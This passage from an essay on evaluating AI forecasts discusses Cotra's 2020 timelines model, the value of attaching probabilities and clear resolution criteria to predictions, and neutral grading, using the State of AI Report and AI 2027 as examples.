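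A detailed forecast also lets readers see which assumption failed, which they couldn't do from a final date alone. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines combined separate estimates of spending, the price of computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. A commenter on the grading quotes a retrospective by Alexander, which found that Cotra had been close on spending and prices but had assumed efficiency would improve by 30% a year, when it improved by about 200%.

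This is a good defence of including detail, but not of leaving out probabilities. Cotra's model had both detail and probabilities. A long story without probabilities gives its author many chances to be right about something, and readers can't tell which misses should count heavily.

### Fixing the terms in advance

An author can add a probability to a prediction in a few seconds, but must do so before the outcome is known. Specifying what would count as the prediction coming true takes more effort. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how a forecaster who had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year first decided that the prediction had failed, then found the case more ambiguous. One of the State of AI Report's open predictions reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It includes no definition of AGI, and its authors will judge whether it came true.

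The prediction about data centres could have been two questions: whether a candidate who campaigned against a data centre would win a primary for governor, and whether exit polls in any governor's race would rank data centres among voters' top three concerns. With 60% on the first and 10% on the second, the authors would not have needed partial credit. A story like *AI 2027* could give a range with a probability for each number, such as an 80% chance that the best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 would be between 74% and 88%, and specify whether parallel attempts count.

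The grader should be someone with nothing to gain from the verdict, chosen before the outcome is known. Edison's published conditions are a partial substitute. For example, Edison will change the verdict on open-source AI back to "open" if the gap exceeds about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Such conditions limit Edison's freedom from now on, but Edison chose the eight claims two years after the essay appeared, when some of the answers were already visible.

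The State of AI Report gave no probabilities for its first 69 predictions, and later graders cannot recover the ones its authors had in mind. The authors can still add probabilities to the nine predictions they have made for 2027.
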